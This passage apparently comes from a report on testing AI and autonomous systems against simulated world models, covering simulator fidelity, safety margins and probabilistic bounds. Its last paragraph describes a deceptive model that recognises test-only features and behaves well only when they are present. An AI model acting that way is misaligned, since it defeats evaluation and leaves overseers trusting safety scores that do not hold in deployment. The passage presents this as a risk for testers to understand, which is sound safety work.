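A proof at Level 9 or 10 holds relative to what Dalrymple and colleagues call a world model, a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. In simulator-based testing, the simulator is the world model. A valid GP certificate therefore proves that the system passes in the simulator on every input in W, but it doesn't cover any rain, sensor faults or human drivers that the simulator leaves out.

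Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models too, from Level 0 to Level 5. A trained black-box simulator is at Level 1, and a model formally verified against the laws of physics is at Level 4. AutoODD's aircraft test used GPT-4o to create images from templates of real scenes, so its world model is near the bottom of the scale. The driving study used an established vehicle simulator, but the other car followed a simple speed profile, and Awasthi and colleagues call their road setting oversimplified.

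A tester can allow for the gap with a safety margin. If the real score is never more than η below the simulated one, a lower limit above η in the simulator is enough to rule out a real failure. In the F-16 tests that began at 2,350 feet, the lowest altitude found was 11.6 feet, so if the simulator overstated altitude by 12 feet, the real aircraft would have crashed. The tester can estimate η only by comparing simulated and real runs, and has to assume that the error is no larger at inputs where the two haven't been compared. Liao and colleagues used a real robot because even good simulators differ from reality in appearance and physics.

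Another way is to bound the probability that the simulator is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a world model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A system that provably meets its specification in the model for n steps then meets it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.1%, this lower bound is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000.

A tester can run a chatbot without a simulator and check its replies directly. This is enough to test rules about what the model writes, but not rules about what happens as a result. Whether advice harms someone depends on the person who follows it, and whether an agent's command does damage depends on the computer that runs it. Testers usually have to simulate those consequences.

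The system may also react to the simulation itself. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a deceptive model could recognize features found only in tests and behave well whenever they are present. The safety score would then depend on an input that has one value in every test and another in deployment. The tests would provide no data for a GP to estimate how the score changes with that input, however smooth the score was in the others.
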